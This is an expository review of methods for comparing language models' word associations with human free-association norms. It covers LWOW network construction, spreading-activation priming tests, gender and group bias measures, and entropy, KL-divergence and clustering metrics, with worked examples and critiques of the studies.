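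Sampled answers and probabilities can measure the same thing. If a researcher uses the same prompt for both and samples at temperature 1, the share of answers that are *sand* estimates the model's probability of answering *sand*. Hu and Levy instead contrast asking a model a question with measuring the probability it assigns to ordinary text. Measuring the probability of text is easy for grammar, because a researcher can compare "the keys are" with "the keys is" without asking anything. Associations have no obvious equivalent, because the probability of *sand* after "we walked along the beach and felt the" depends on the whole sentence as well as on *beach*.

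Xiao and colleagues defend prompting because it resembles the human test. People also read instructions, see a cue and write down words, and neither cosines nor lists of token probabilities reproduce that procedure. This is a good reason to use prompting for comparing a model's answers with people's. But Xiao and colleagues accept that prompting may obscure the model's internal representations, and they suggest combining it with direct measures of probability.

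### The methods compared on five tasks

Song and colleagues tested vectors and prompted models on the same five tasks, all based on human data:

- In multiple choice, the model picks the word most associated with a cue from three candidates. For *accept*, the correct answer is *receive*.
- In open association, it has to find the most common human response without a list of candidates.
- In reverse association, it has to find the word that links five hints. For *plane*, *fresh*, *water*, *breathe* and *force*, that word is *air*.
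- In the triad task, it chooses the most closely related pair out of three words. From *banana*, *cherry* and *pineapple*, people choose *banana* and *pineapple*.
- The remote triad task is the same, but with words that have little to do with each other, such as *fence*, *mask* and *salt*.

Song and colleagues ranked the options by cosine similarity for the vector models and gave the prompted models short instructions without examples. The table shows the percentage of items on which each model matched the human answer. FastText is a program that computes fixed word vectors, and the BERT vectors come from words without a surrounding sentence.

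| Task | FastText (largest version) | BERT (base version) | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83.3 | 58.3 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 79.5 |
| Open association | 5.5 | 3.2 | 30.1 | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| Reverse association | 24.1 | 5.5 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Triads | 69.0 | 44.0 | 62.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| Remote triads | 63.0 | 36.0 | 63.0 | 46.0 | 38.0 |

The biggest difference is in open association, the task most like an ordinary association test. The prompted models found the top human response about six times as often as FastText. With only three candidates to choose from, FastText did almost as well as the prompted models, so its vectors contain much of the relevant information but are much less useful for picking one word out of a whole vocabulary.

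BERT did badly throughout, and putting the words into generic sentences made it worse on all five tasks. But its score also depends on how researchers extract the vectors. Rodriguez and Merlo found the top human response for 13% of cues using the vectors in BERT's vocabulary, while Song and colleagues found it for 3% using vectors from the final layer. The two studies also used different cues and candidate words, so the choice of layer may explain only part of the gap.

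Song and colleagues conclude that prompted models are better at retrieving words and fixed vectors are better at judging which words belong together. The finding about judging depends on the prompt. With the longer prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 75% on triads, compared with FastText's 69%, and GPT-4.1 scored 68% on remote triads, compared with 66% for the best fixed vectors. Song and colleagues warn that comparing cosines with prompts may favor the prompted models, because the instructions describe the task.

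The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. The scoring accepts only the most common human answer, and people often disagree. In one remote triad, *fear*, *guest* and *price*, the most popular pair was *fear* and *price*, but only 42.5% of people chose it, so a person picked at random would be marked wrong more often than not. *Total* is the most common response to *absolute*, but few people give it. A model that gives a different response fails to predict the group's favourite, but it may still be behaving just like an individual person.

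### Models that reason before they answer

People told to give the first word that comes to mind are meant to respond before they have time to reflect. The instruction is less clear for a language model, which assigns probabilities to all tokens at once, so "first" can only mean the first word in the output.

Reasoning models make the instruction stranger still. They write out intermediate text before giving an answer, and in that text they may list several associations, compare them and choose one. The answer then depends on the reasoning as well as on the cue. If *z* stands for a possible reasoning text, the probability of response *r* to cue *c* is

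$$P(r|c)=\sum_{z}P(z|c)\,P(r|c,z)$$

When a model reasons before it answers, a researcher can still estimate how often it gives each word by prompting it a hundred times and counting the answers. Calculating this from next-token probabilities is no longer practical, because the researcher would have to sum over every text the model might write before the answer. The first word of the final answer may also be the tenth one that came up in the reasoning.

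Song and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning on Qwen3, which can run with reasoning switched on or off. They used the short prompt and a temperature close to zero, with 100 items for the remote triads and 200 for each of the other tasks. Reasoning raised the score from 84.5% to 89% in multiple choice, from 23% to 28% in reverse association and from 38% to 45% on remote triads. The score on ordinary triads hardly changed, and in open association it fell from 32.5% to 28.5%.

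This fits the idea that deliberation helps a model solve puzzles but makes it worse at giving the answers people usually give. The evidence is thin, however, because a drop of four points is only eight cues out of 200, which could easily be chance, and the open task required thirty ranked words rather than the first association. A better test would give a reasoning model each SWOW cue a hundred times in both modes, ask for a single word each time, and compare the two sets of answers with the human percentages.

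## Building a semantic network from a model's answers

To turn a table of cues and responses into a semantic network, a researcher treats each word as a node and links every cue to its responses. The network can show relations that are hard to see in the table, such as a path from *doctor* to *ambulance* through *hospital*. But its shape also depends on how the researcher cleans the answers and which links they keep. LWOW is a good example because Abramski and colleagues put the human answers and those of three models through the same steps.

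### From the prompt to a clean list

The LWOW prompt asks for three words, gives the example of *sea*, forbids any other text and tells the model to keep its answers as short as possible. Abramski and colleagues ran it 100 times for each of the 12,282 SWOW cues on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They did not report the temperature. Rodriguez and colleagues asked for it without success and suspect it was not the default of 1.

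Abramski and colleagues then cleaned the answers. They put everything in lower case, removed *a*, *an*, *the* and *to* from the start of responses, corrected spelling with the SWOW project's own dictionary, and restored missing hyphens and spaces, so that *checkin* became *check-in*. They also made plural nouns singular. If 12 people answer *tree* with *leaf* and nine answer with *leaves*, the network has one link of weight 21 instead of two weaker ones. They did not merge verb forms, so *cook* and *cooking* remain separate words, and the associations are split between them.

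Merging plural cues with singular ones left some cues with more than 100 sets of answers, so they drew 100 at random for each of those cues. Where a model had produced fewer than 100, they filled the gap with blanks. Finally, they deleted responses that repeated the cue or each other. This left 11,545 cues, to which people had given 116,640 different responses, Llama 105,367, Mistral 41,369 and Haiku 15,275.

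Some of these responses are clearly not associations. One person typed "accidentally pressed enter instead of no more associations". Mistral often answered *input*, *output* or *association*, apparently repeating words from its instructions. No simple rule removes such answers, because *input* makes sense as a response to *feedback* but not to *monkey*. Abramski and colleagues left them in the published data and relied on later filters to remove most of the nonsense from the networks.

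### From answers to links

Each link runs from a cue word to a response, and its weight is the number of times that response occurred. Abramski and colleagues removed the direction of the links to make the later analysis easier. Where two words had links both ways, they kept the larger weight. If 69 people answer *canary* with *bird* and six answer *bird* with *canary*, the network has a single link of weight 69. This removes the asymmetry that distinguishes human associations from cosines.

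They then applied three filters. The first removed every word missing from WordNet, including strings like *printassociatedwordsinputword* but also sensible phrases. *Input* stayed because it is in WordNet. The second removed every link of weight 1, on the grounds that at least two people, or two runs of a model, should share an association. The third kept only the largest group of words connected to one another by some path, because activation cannot reach an isolated word.

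| Network | Words before | Links before | Words after | Links after | Links kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 116,640 | 1,164,026 | 24,308 | 317,344 | 27% |
| Mistral | 42,073 | 417,697 | 20,339 | 199,103 | 48% |
| Llama | 105,777 | 770,458 | 38,987 | 546,866 | 71% |
| Haiku | 17,679 | 77,698 | 15,596 | 64,599 | 83% |

The filters removed nearly three quarters of the human links but only a sixth of Haiku's. The human network had about 50% more links than Llama's before filtering, but Llama's had about 70% more than the human one afterwards. The same data could therefore be used to argue that people have richer associations than Llama, or the reverse. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) reports that human networks were larger than AI-generated ones in every dataset, but such a result should be interpreted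 with the filters in mind.

The second filter probably caused much of this, because it affects people and models differently. A hundred people will produce many answers that nobody else gives, whereas a hundred runs of one model draw on the same probabilities each time, so even an odd answer has a fair chance of coming up twice. The filter therefore discards one person's unusual association as noise but keeps a model's unusual association if the model repeats it.

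*LLM-Generated Word Association Norms* (Abramski, Lavorati and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, built its networks differently. It kept the direction of the links, didn't remove links of weight 1, and included only words that were both cues and responses. Its human network had about three times as many links as its Mistral network, compared with 1.6 times in the filtered LWOW networks. The two studies also cleaned the answers differently, so the construction rules may not account for the whole difference.

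### How many links the networks share

Abramski and colleagues compared only links between words that occur in both networks. They measured overlap by dividing the number of links the two networks share by the number found in either. The first row below gives this measure, and the other two rows follow from the percentages they report for each network separately.

| Percentage of links | Mistral | Llama | Haiku |
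|---|---|---|---|
| Found in both networks, out of all links in either | 23 | 13 | 15 |
| Human links that the model's network also has | 31 | 30 | 16 |
| The model's links that the human network also has | 49 | 19 | 76 |

Llama and Haiku have similar overall scores, but their networks differ from the human one in opposite ways. Haiku's network is small and lacks most of the human links, but three quarters of the links it has are also human ones. Llama's network contains nearly twice as many of the human links as Haiku's, along with a great many that people did not give.

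The figures would be even lower if they covered each whole network, because they exclude links to the 47% of words in Llama's network that do not occur in the human one. But the measure does not use link weights, so a link that two people gave counts as much as one that 80 people gave. If the networks differ mostly in their weak links, 23% understates how similar they are. Abramski and colleagues do not report how much the networks of two separate groups of people overlap after the same filtering, which would be a useful comparison.

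Some of the disagreement concerns strong links. In Abramski and colleagues' 2024 data, *cat* is the most common human response to *dog*, but it is not among Mistral's ten most common responses. Mistral's top two are *bark* and *pet*.

### Spreading activation

To find out whether the networks behave like human memory, Abramski and colleagues simulated spreading activation, the process by which, in theory, reading a word activates its neighbours in memory. Siew (2019), in *spreadr*, published a program that does this for any network. At each step, every active word keeps a fixed share of its activation and passes the rest to its neighbours. In a network with weighted links, the neighbours receive amounts proportional to the weights:

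$$a_{t+1}(n)=\rho\,a_t(n)+(1-\rho)\sum_m \frac{w_{mn}}{\sum_k w_{mk}}\,a_t(m)$$

Here *a* is the activation of a word at step *t*, *ρ* is the share it keeps, and *w* is the weight of a link.

Suppose *doctor* is linked to *nurse* with weight 20 and to *hospital* with weight 30, and *hospital* is also linked to *ambulance* with weight 20. *Doctor* starts with 100 units and keeps half. The other 50 are divided in the ratio 20 to 30, so *nurse* gets 20 and *hospital* gets 30. At the second step, *hospital* keeps 15 units, returns 9 to *doctor* and passes 6 to *ambulance*, which has no direct link to *doctor*.

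| | doctor | nurse | hospital | ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| After two steps | 44 | 20 | 30 | 6 |
| In the long run | 35.7 | 14.3 | 35.7 | 14.3 |

The last row would be the same if the 100 units had started at *ambulance*. In a connected network whose links have no direction, each word's activation eventually becomes proportional to the total weight of its links, wherever the activation started. A simulation that runs too long therefore shows only which words are best connected. Even a shorter simulation is biased towards well-connected words such as *money*.

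Abramski and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They stopped the spread of activation after twice as many steps as the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two words furthest apart. They then put the results in a table, with a column for each starting word and a row for every word in the network, and rescaled the columns and then the rows. After this, a high value for *nurse* in the *doctor* column means that *nurse* received more activation from *doctor* than it usually does from other starting words.

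Siew calls the choice of settings "somewhat arbitrary" and recommends checking that results hold across a range of them. In her simulation of word recognition, she tried nine values for the share of activation a word keeps. Abramski and colleagues used the default of one half.

### A test that all four networks pass

People recognise a word faster if they have just seen a related one, an effect called semantic priming. For example, they identify *coral* as a word sooner after seeing *reef* than after seeing *snob*. The word shown first is the prime, and the word they identify is the target. In *The semantic priming project*, Hutchison, Balota and colleagues (2013) collected response times for 1,661 targets from 768 people at four universities.

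Abramski and colleagues took 50 of these targets, each with a related and an unrelated prime. They activated each prime in each network and recorded how much activation reached the target. If the networks work like memory, a target should receive more activation from its related prime than from its unrelated one, and the targets that receive the most should be the ones people recognise fastest.

| Network | Effect size, related against unrelated primes | Correlation between activation and reaction time |
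|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.870 | −0.626 |
| Mistral | 0.859 | −0.615 |
| Llama | 0.869 | −0.614 |
| Haiku | 0.866 | −0.662 |

All four networks pass, and Abramski and colleagues conclude that their data are valid for studying priming in models as well as people. The effect sizes are almost identical, but this is less impressive than it looks. They come from the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the 50 differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that go in the expected direction. The usual effect size is the test statistic *Z* divided by the square root of the number of pairs. If all 50 differences go the right way, that gives

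$$\frac{Z_{\max}}{\sqrt{50}}=\frac{637.5/103.6}{7.07}\approx 0.870$$

If Abramski and colleagues used this formula, the human network got the highest possible score and the other three fell just short of it, so the measure cannot meaningfully rank the four networks.

The 50 targets also seem to have been easy. The effect size for people's reaction times is −0.87, so the related prime must have helped with practically every target. Siew ran a similar simulation on a network from the South Florida norms with 100 randomly drawn targets, and her correlations with reaction time were only −0.25 to −0.27. Her network ignored link weights, and she did not rescale the results in the same way, which may explain part of the difference.

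Even the correlations of −0.61 to −0.66 may show little more than the effect sizes do. They cover all 100 pairs, half related and half unrelated. A crude measure that gives every related pair a 1 and every unrelated pair a 0 could have a rank correlation with reaction time as strong as −0.87, although it can't distinguish closely related pairs from loosely related ones. A more demanding test would calculate the correlation within the related pairs alone.

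Another weakness of the word pairs is that people had already connected each related prime with its target in a free-association test, so a network of free associations is likely to place them close together. *Different influences on lexical priming for integrative, thematic, and taxonomic relations* reports that the Semantic Priming Project took its targets from the South Florida free-association norms and paired each with its primary associate and one other associate.

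The result is still useful as a check on the data, because a network would have failed the test if the model had answered at random or if the cleaning had scrambled its answers. Passing shows that a network places related words near each other, but not that the network is humanlike. Networks that share only 13% to 23% of their links with the human network did about as well as the human network itself, and Haiku's network, which lacks 84% of the human links, had the highest correlation.

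An experiment with another family of models supports this reading. In *LLM-Generated Semantic Networks Predict Semantic Priming Effects on Human Reaction Times*, Kinney (2025) took 4,988 words and, for each one, asked two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 which of the others it was related to and how. Kinney ran each version at four temperatures and with four limits on output length, producing 32 networks. The smaller version's networks were dense, and any two words were at most four or five links apart. The larger version's networks were sparse and broken into separate pieces, and some connected words were eight to ten links apart.

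In all 32 networks, people responded more slowly when the prime and target were further apart. The smaller model's networks predicted reaction times better, even though about 25% of the relations it listed included a word that was not on the list, compared with 6% for the larger model. Kinney takes the results as a sign that models can reconstruct quite faithfully how people organise concepts, and suggests that human memory may be just as densely connected. But networks this different can't all be faithful reconstructions of how people organise concepts. Since they all predict priming, the prediction by itself is weak evidence for any particular structure.

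Other tests do find differences between the networks. Zhang and Ma, who studied the same three models, found that words in the human networks had more links than words in any model's network. Human associations were the best at predicting people's ratings of words, and Llama's were the worst. The models' groups of closely connected words matched the human groups better than chance, but only partly. To support a claim that a model resembles people, a study has to use measures like these, which a model can fail.

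### Measuring stereotypes with the same procedure

Researchers can also use the priming simulation to measure social bias. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) activated *man* and *woman* separately and compared how much activation reached words such as *logical* and *gentle*. In their simplified example, *doctor* has a final activation of 0.3 after *man* and 0.2 after *woman*, so it is more strongly associated with *man* in the network.

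The full test of gender stereotypes uses five pairs of primes: *woman* and *man*, *female* and *male*, *girl* and *boy*, *mother* and *father*, and *feminine* and *masculine*. The targets are 25 adjectives that are stereotypically female, such as *compassionate*, and 25 that are stereotypically male, such as *forceful*. For each adjective *t* and each pair of a female prime *f* and a male prime *m*, the bias is

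$$D(t)=\begin{cases}A_f(t)-A_m(t) & \text{if } t \text{ is a female stereotype}\\ A_m(t)-A_f(t) & \text{if } t \text{ is a male stereotype}\end{cases}$$

where *A* is the rescaled activation. A positive value means that the network follows the stereotype. This gives 125 differences for each set of adjectives, which the Wilcoxon test turns into an effect size. The 125 are not independent, since each adjective appears five times, so the test probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

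All four networks showed gender stereotypes, which were strongest in the human network and weakest in Mistral's. Llama's male stereotypes were stronger than its female ones, while the reverse was true of Mistral and Haiku. The networks can also be used to trace the path between two words. In the human network, the path from *feminine* to *compassionate* is shorter than the path from *feminine* to *forceful*, which passes through several words related to sex. Haiku's paths contain fewer words overall and none related to sex.

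The 2025 network ranking, which puts Mistral last, is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier findings. In the 2024 study, Mistral's most common responses to *woman* included *hair*, *makeup*, *beauty* and *fashion*, whereas people mostly gave words like *man*, *female*, *girl* and *lady*. Abramski and colleagues described Mistral's answers as blatantly stereotyped and concluded that its gender bias was stronger than people's. Both results may be correct, because the first is based on Mistral's most common responses to two cues, and the second on fifty adjectives that don't include *makeup* or *fashion*. If so, the finding that Mistral is more biased than people applies to the 2024 measure and not to the model as a whole.

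Removing the direction of the links also loses information. Suppose many people answer *nurse* with *woman*, but hardly anyone answers *woman* with *nurse*. The first pattern reflects how people picture nurses and the second reflects what women bring to mind, but the network combines them into one strong link.

Abramski and colleagues also tested whether activation from the names of religious, ethnic and sexual-orientation groups tends to reach pleasant or unpleasant words. *Muslim* leaned towards unpleasant words in the human network but towards pleasant ones in all three models' networks. *African* leaned towards unpleasant words in all four. The human network showed almost no bias about sexual orientation, but the primes for that test were *straight*, *gay*, *lesbian* and *bisexual*, and *straight* also describes lines and hair. The network has one node for each spelling, so it mixes associations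 with the group and with the other meaning. Abramski and colleagues mention this kind of problem in connection with *black* and *white*.

The results for political parties depend on whether researchers rescale a column or row by dividing it by the sum of its values (the L1 norm) or by the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). Under L2, in the human network, Republicans had stronger associations than Democrats with all eight emotions tested, including both joy and sadness. Under L1, Republicans were associated with anger, disgust, fear and sadness, and Democrats with joy and trust. Abramski and colleagues, who used L2 for their other tests, say they chose L1 for this one because its result agreed better with a psychological theory in which joy and sadness are opposites. Because this pattern helped them choose the method, it can't also serve as evidence that the method works.

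A network could get all 50 pairs in the priming validation right and still be unreliable for the stereotype test. The validation showed that *reef*, which people readily associate with *coral*, activates it much more than *snob* does. The stereotype test relies on much smaller differences, such as whether *logical* is slightly closer to *man* than to *woman*, often through several intermediate words.

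### What "implicit" means for a model

Psychologists call a bias implicit when it affects someone's behaviour without their intending it, perhaps against their stated beliefs. The standard measure is the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. Someone who sorts faster when *man* and *science* share a response key than when *woman* and *science* do is said to associate men with science. Abramski and colleagues present their method as a counterpart to this test and cite evidence that people's free associations are related to their implicit attitudes.

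For a model, "implicit" could mean several things. In the weakest sense, a bias is implicit if it appears when the prompt did not mention it. The LWOW prompt does not mention gender, so a gender stereotype in the answers is implicit in this sense. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) found another such bias in existing sets of free associations. Both people and models gave more masculine responses to abstract cues than to concrete ones, though neither had been asked about gender or abstractness.

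A stronger meaning is that the bias lies in the model's internal representations. Abramski and colleagues use the word in roughly this way when they describe their method as tapping into structures encoded in the models. However, they build a network from a model's answers and simulate spreading activation in that network, without examining the model's internals. The activation levels are calculated from a table of responses, and Llama need not do anything similar when it processes *woman*. Abramski and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompt-based association tests predicted biased decisions better than measures taken from a model's vectors did. That is a reason to take the answers seriously as behaviour, but it does not show that the bias lies in the model's internal representations.

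The psychological meaning, in which a person has an attitude that they don't endorse or can't control, fits a model least well. Abramski and colleagues suggest that the models' favourable associations with *muslim* may come from developers' efforts to train out prejudice. If so, free association does not bypass a model's training in what to say, and the answers may partly reflect the same training that makes a model give polite answers when someone asks it directly about Muslims. The psychological meaning is also hard to apply to the human network, which pools answers from thousands of volunteers, so a bias in it need not be an unconscious attitude of any one of them.

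In a follow-up study, *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) built three networks each for people, Mistral and Llama to try to separate quick associations from more considered knowledge. The first network contains free associations and stands for fast, intuitive thinking, which psychologists call System 1. The other two stand for slow, deliberate thinking, or System 2. One links words to the words in their definitions, and the other links them to synonyms, opposites, and broader and narrower terms. The researchers then measured gender bias in all the networks with 172 target words about personality, home and career, art and science, and professions.

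For all four topics, stereotypes in the human data were strongest in the free-association network and much weaker in the other two. The models' data showed no consistent pattern. In the network of Llama's definitions, for example, all the professions, including the stereotypically female ones, were on average closer to the male primes. The paper concludes that structured knowledge helps regulate bias in people but not in these models, and that this points to a fundamental difference between human and machine cognition.

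The comparison is uneven because the human free associations come from SWOW volunteers, while the definitions and categories used for the human network come from WordNet, which specialists compiled. A dictionary definition of *nurse* leaves out women because lexicographers omit such associations, so it is little evidence of what a volunteer who answers *nurse* with *woman* has in mind. The models had to write their own definitions and categories when prompted. Asked for the opposite of *chair*, for which WordNet has no entry, they tended to answer *table*. Abramski and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack a clear grasp of categories, though a person given the same instruction might well say *table* too. A fairer test would give ordinary people the same prompts for definitions and opposites that the models received.

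## Measuring how a model's associations differ from human ones

A model's answers to the same cues may resemble people's on one measure and not on another. Suppose that, of ten people given a cue, four answer with the word A, three with B, two with C and one with D. A model given the same cue ten times answers A nine times and B once. Its most common answer is the same as people's, and it gives no answer that people don't give. But it never answers C or D, and its answers vary much less.

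Xiao and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with the people in SWOW on six of the measures described below. They ran over a million trials per model, using personas matched to SWOW participants. Each cue appeared between 63 and 100 times, 86 on average, with up to three answers each time. They used each model's default temperature, 1 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama, so differences between the models may partly come from this setting.

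### How often each word comes up

Association frequency is the number of times a word appears as a response, whatever the cue:

$$F(r)=\sum_{c} n(r,c)$$

Here *n(r,c)* is the number of times *r* is the answer to cue *c*. In the example, the cue adds 4 to the frequency of A among people and 9 in the model. Suppose six people and one run of the model answer a second cue with A. The frequency of A is then 10 for both people and the model, although their answers differ greatly on each cue. The measure shows how prominent a word is across all the answers, but not which cues produce it.

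Human frequencies predict how fast people respond to words, and Xiao and colleagues tested whether the models' frequencies do too. They used response times from lexical decision, naming (reading a word aloud) and semantic decision (judging whether a word is concrete or abstract). The table gives the strength of each correlation with response time, first without controls and then, in brackets, after controlling for how often the word occurs in film and television subtitles.

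| Task | Human frequencies | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision | .54 (.27) | .39 (.18) | .33 (.13) |
| Naming | .39 (.18) | .25 (.08) | .22 (.05) |
| Semantic decision | .31 (.19) | .17 (.05) | .25 (.15) |

The human frequencies are the best predictor in every comparison. In lexical decision, they account for about 29% of the variation, compared with 15% for GPT-4o and 11% for Llama. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models mostly capture simple statistics such as word frequency, not deeper associations. That seems too strong for Llama in the semantic task, where it keeps most of its predictive power after controlling for subtitles. Llama also predicts better than GPT-4o in that task, despite the paper's summary that GPT-4o was consistently more humanlike.

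The models may do worse partly because they give fewer different answers. Every word a model never gives has a frequency of zero, so the measure can't show which of those words people recognise faster.

### Overlap of the most common answers

A simple way to compare two sets of answers is to take the *k* most common words from each and count how many they share:

$$O_k=\frac{|P_k\cap Q_k|}{k}$$

*P* stands for people and *Q* for the model. In the example, the overlap is 100% for both the top answer and the top two answers, but 50% for the top four because the model produced only two different answers. None of these figures reflects that 40% of people answered A, compared with 90% of the model's runs.

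The top answer is also an unstable basis for comparison when people are closely divided. If one of the ten people had answered B instead of A, B would have been the most common human answer, and the model would have scored zero. Some researchers avoid this by giving each answer a typicality score based on how common it is among people.

Xiao and colleagues compared the 100 words with the highest association frequency among people, GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o's list shared 54 words with the human list, and Llama's shared 43. *Water* and *money* were prominent in all three lists, while *sex* ranked higher among people and *computer* higher in the models. The researchers suspect that developers' controls on vulgar content partly explain why *sex* ranked lower in the models. The overlaps are hard to judge without knowing how many words the lists from two separate groups of people would share. A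 word ranked 95th on one list and 105th on the other also counts as unshared, though its two frequencies may be nearly the same.

### How widely the answers spread

Association entropy measures how varied the answers to one cue are:

$$H=-\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)$$

where *p(r)* is the share of answers that are *r*. For the ten people this is

$$-(0.4\log_2 0.4+0.3\log_2 0.3+0.2\log_2 0.2+0.1\log_2 0.1)\approx 1.85\text{ bits}$$

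and for the model it is 0.47 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns it into a number of answers. The people's answers are as varied as 3.6 equally common words would be, and the model's are as varied as 1.4. If everyone gave the same answer, the entropy would be zero.

Entropy depends only on the percentage of answers each word receives, so a model that answered W, X, Y and Z four, three, two and one times would have the same entropy as the human answers while sharing none of them.

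In Xiao and colleagues' data, the average entropy was 2.86 bits lower for GPT-4o than for people, and 2.91 bits lower for Llama. This is the largest and simplest difference in the study. If entropy is converted to the number of equally common words that would produce it, the human number for a typical cue is about seven times the models' number. The gap is more striking because even a model that gave the same three different words in every trial would have an entropy of log₂(3), or 1.58 bits.

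Lowering the temperature lowers the entropy of a model's answers. Suppose a model has 100 possible one-token answers whose probabilities at temperature 1 are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100. Their entropy is about 5.3 bits, but at a temperature of 0.6 it falls to about 3.1 bits. A large part of Llama's gap could therefore come from its temperature setting, and at equal temperatures Llama might well have given more varied answers than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's gap needs another explanation, since a temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. Xiao and colleagues mention temperature as a limitation but believe that such technical factors explain only a small part of the difference. They did not try a second temperature, so this explanation of Llama's gap remains a guess.

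### What the personas changed

Entropy differed by 0.31 bits between people with a bachelor's degree and people who had only finished high school, and the personas largely failed to reproduce this gap. GPT-4o's gap was only about a seventh as large, though the paper describes it as "slightly smaller". People with a bachelor's degree also gave more varied answers than people with a master's degree, by 0.136 bits, and neither model reproduced that difference. Patterns for gender and age looked more similar between people and models.

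Group size may partly explain the human differences. Entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low. Two people who give one answer each can produce at most 1 bit of entropy, however varied the population they come from. If more of the answers to each cue came from people with bachelor's degrees than from the other groups, their entropy would be higher for this reason alone. The models would show the effect much less, even with groups of the same sizes, because a few runs bring out most of the words they give. Xiao and colleagues point out that some groups, such as people with no formal education, were very small, but they describe no correction for size. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of people from each group for every cue.

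### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Entropy describes one set of answers at a time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two, answer by answer:

$$KL(P\|Q)=\sum_r P(r)\log_2\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}$$

The divergence is zero if the people's percentages *P* and the model's percentages *Q* are identical. In the example, A contributes −0.47 bits and B contributes 0.48, so the two almost cancel out. But the model never answers C or D, so the formula divides by zero for these words and the divergence is infinite.

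To get a finite number, a researcher can give the missing answers a very small probability instead of zero. (The other probabilities must then shrink a little, but this hardly affects the result.) If C and D each get 0.001, the total is about 2.2 bits. If they each get 10⁻¹⁰, it is about 9.2 bits. Each tenfold reduction adds about 1 bit, because C and D make up 30% of people's answers and 0.3 × log₂(10) is about 1. The people and the model are the same in both cases, so most of the 9.2 bits comes from the researcher's choice of probability.

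KL divergence also depends on the direction of the comparison. *KL(Q‖P)*, from the model to people, is finite, at 0.89 bits, because people gave every answer that the model gave. *KL(P‖Q)* is sensitive to human answers that the model lacks, and *KL(Q‖P)* to answers the model gives that people don't. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem of zeros by comparing each distribution of answers with the average of the two. It can't exceed 1 bit, and in the example it is 0.26 bits.

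Xiao and colleagues calculated the divergence from people to models and report averages of 11.09 for GPT-4o and 12.46 for Llama. They don't give the base of the logarithm or say how they treated zeros, but the zeros must have had a large effect. A model gave at most 300 answers to each cue, so any word it gave has a share of at least 1/300. The logarithm for such a word can't exceed log₂(300), or about 8.2, and neither can a weighted average of such logarithms. An average above 11 therefore requires words that the models never gave and whose probability the researchers had to supply. With natural logarithms the limit would be even lower, at about 5.7.

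So the averages of 11.09 and 12.46 can't be compared with those of any study that fills in zeros differently. They are probably best read as a rough measure of how much of the human response distribution the models miss. By that measure, GPT-4o misses less than Llama. The difference is far too consistent across cues to be chance, but GPT-4o's higher temperature would also be expected to produce it, because it makes rare words more likely to appear. A comparison between two groups of people would also have helped as a baseline, because each group would miss many of the other's rare answers and so have a high divergence too.

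### Random-walk relatedness

The measures so far compare answers to the same cue. Relatedness compares two cues within one set of answers, and the researcher then checks whether the results agree with people's ratings of the same word pairs. Xiao and colleagues used the SWOW project's random walk. The relatedness of cues *a* and *b* is the cosine between their rows in *G*, the table of the walker's totals:

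$$R(a,b)=\cos(G_a,G_b)$$

An example with a single step shows what the measure is sensitive to. Suppose people answer a second cue with A three times, B four times, C once and D twice, while the model answers it with A eight times and B twice. The cosine between the first and second cues is 0.93 in the human answers and 0.99 in the model's. If a third cue shares no answers with the other two, its cosine with each of them is zero in both sets. The human and model answers therefore group the cues in the same way, even though the model gives only two of the four human answers to the second cue. Agreement with ratings requires only that more closely related pairs get higher scores.

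Both models did well on this test. The table shows how the relatedness scores correlate with people's ratings in three collections of word pairs. Only the SimLex-999 raters were told to judge similarity and ignore looser connections.

| Ratings | Human associations | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | .80 | .79 | .77 |
| MTurk-771 | .77 | .77 | .71 |
| SimLex-999 | .66 | .67 | .66 |

GPT-4o's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the human ones on all three, while Llama's were on SimLex-999 only. Xiao and colleagues regard relatedness as the most consistent similarity between the models and people. This similarity is meaningful, since a model that answered at random would not show it. But the random walk makes up for missing answers by following indirect paths, as it did in the human norms with only one response per person, so it is a poor way to detect that a model has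 lost its rarer associations.

### Clustering

The clustering coefficient measures how often the neighbours of a word are also neighbours of each other. If a word has links to *k* others, and *e* links join those others, it is

$$C=\frac{2e}{k(k-1)}$$

which is the number of links among the neighbours divided by the number there could be. *Family* has a high coefficient in one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, because many of its associates are also associated with one another, while *time* has a low one. Averaging over all words gives a figure for the whole network.

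In the running example, the cue has links to A, B, C and D in the human network. If the only link among these four is between A and B, the coefficient is 1/6, or 0.17, because four neighbours could have six links. In the model's network the cue has links only to A and B. These two are also linked, and only one link is possible between them, so the coefficient is 1. The link between A and B is the same in both networks, and the model's cue has six times the clustering only because C and D are not among its neighbours.

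Xiao and colleagues found higher clustering in both models' networks than in the human one, by 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.047 for Llama, and concluded that the models' words are more densely interconnected. The networks included every cue and response, and they report no correction for network size or density. Because people gave more varied answers than the models, a human cue typically has more neighbours, many of them rare words with few other links. The extra clustering may therefore be another result of the models' low entropy.

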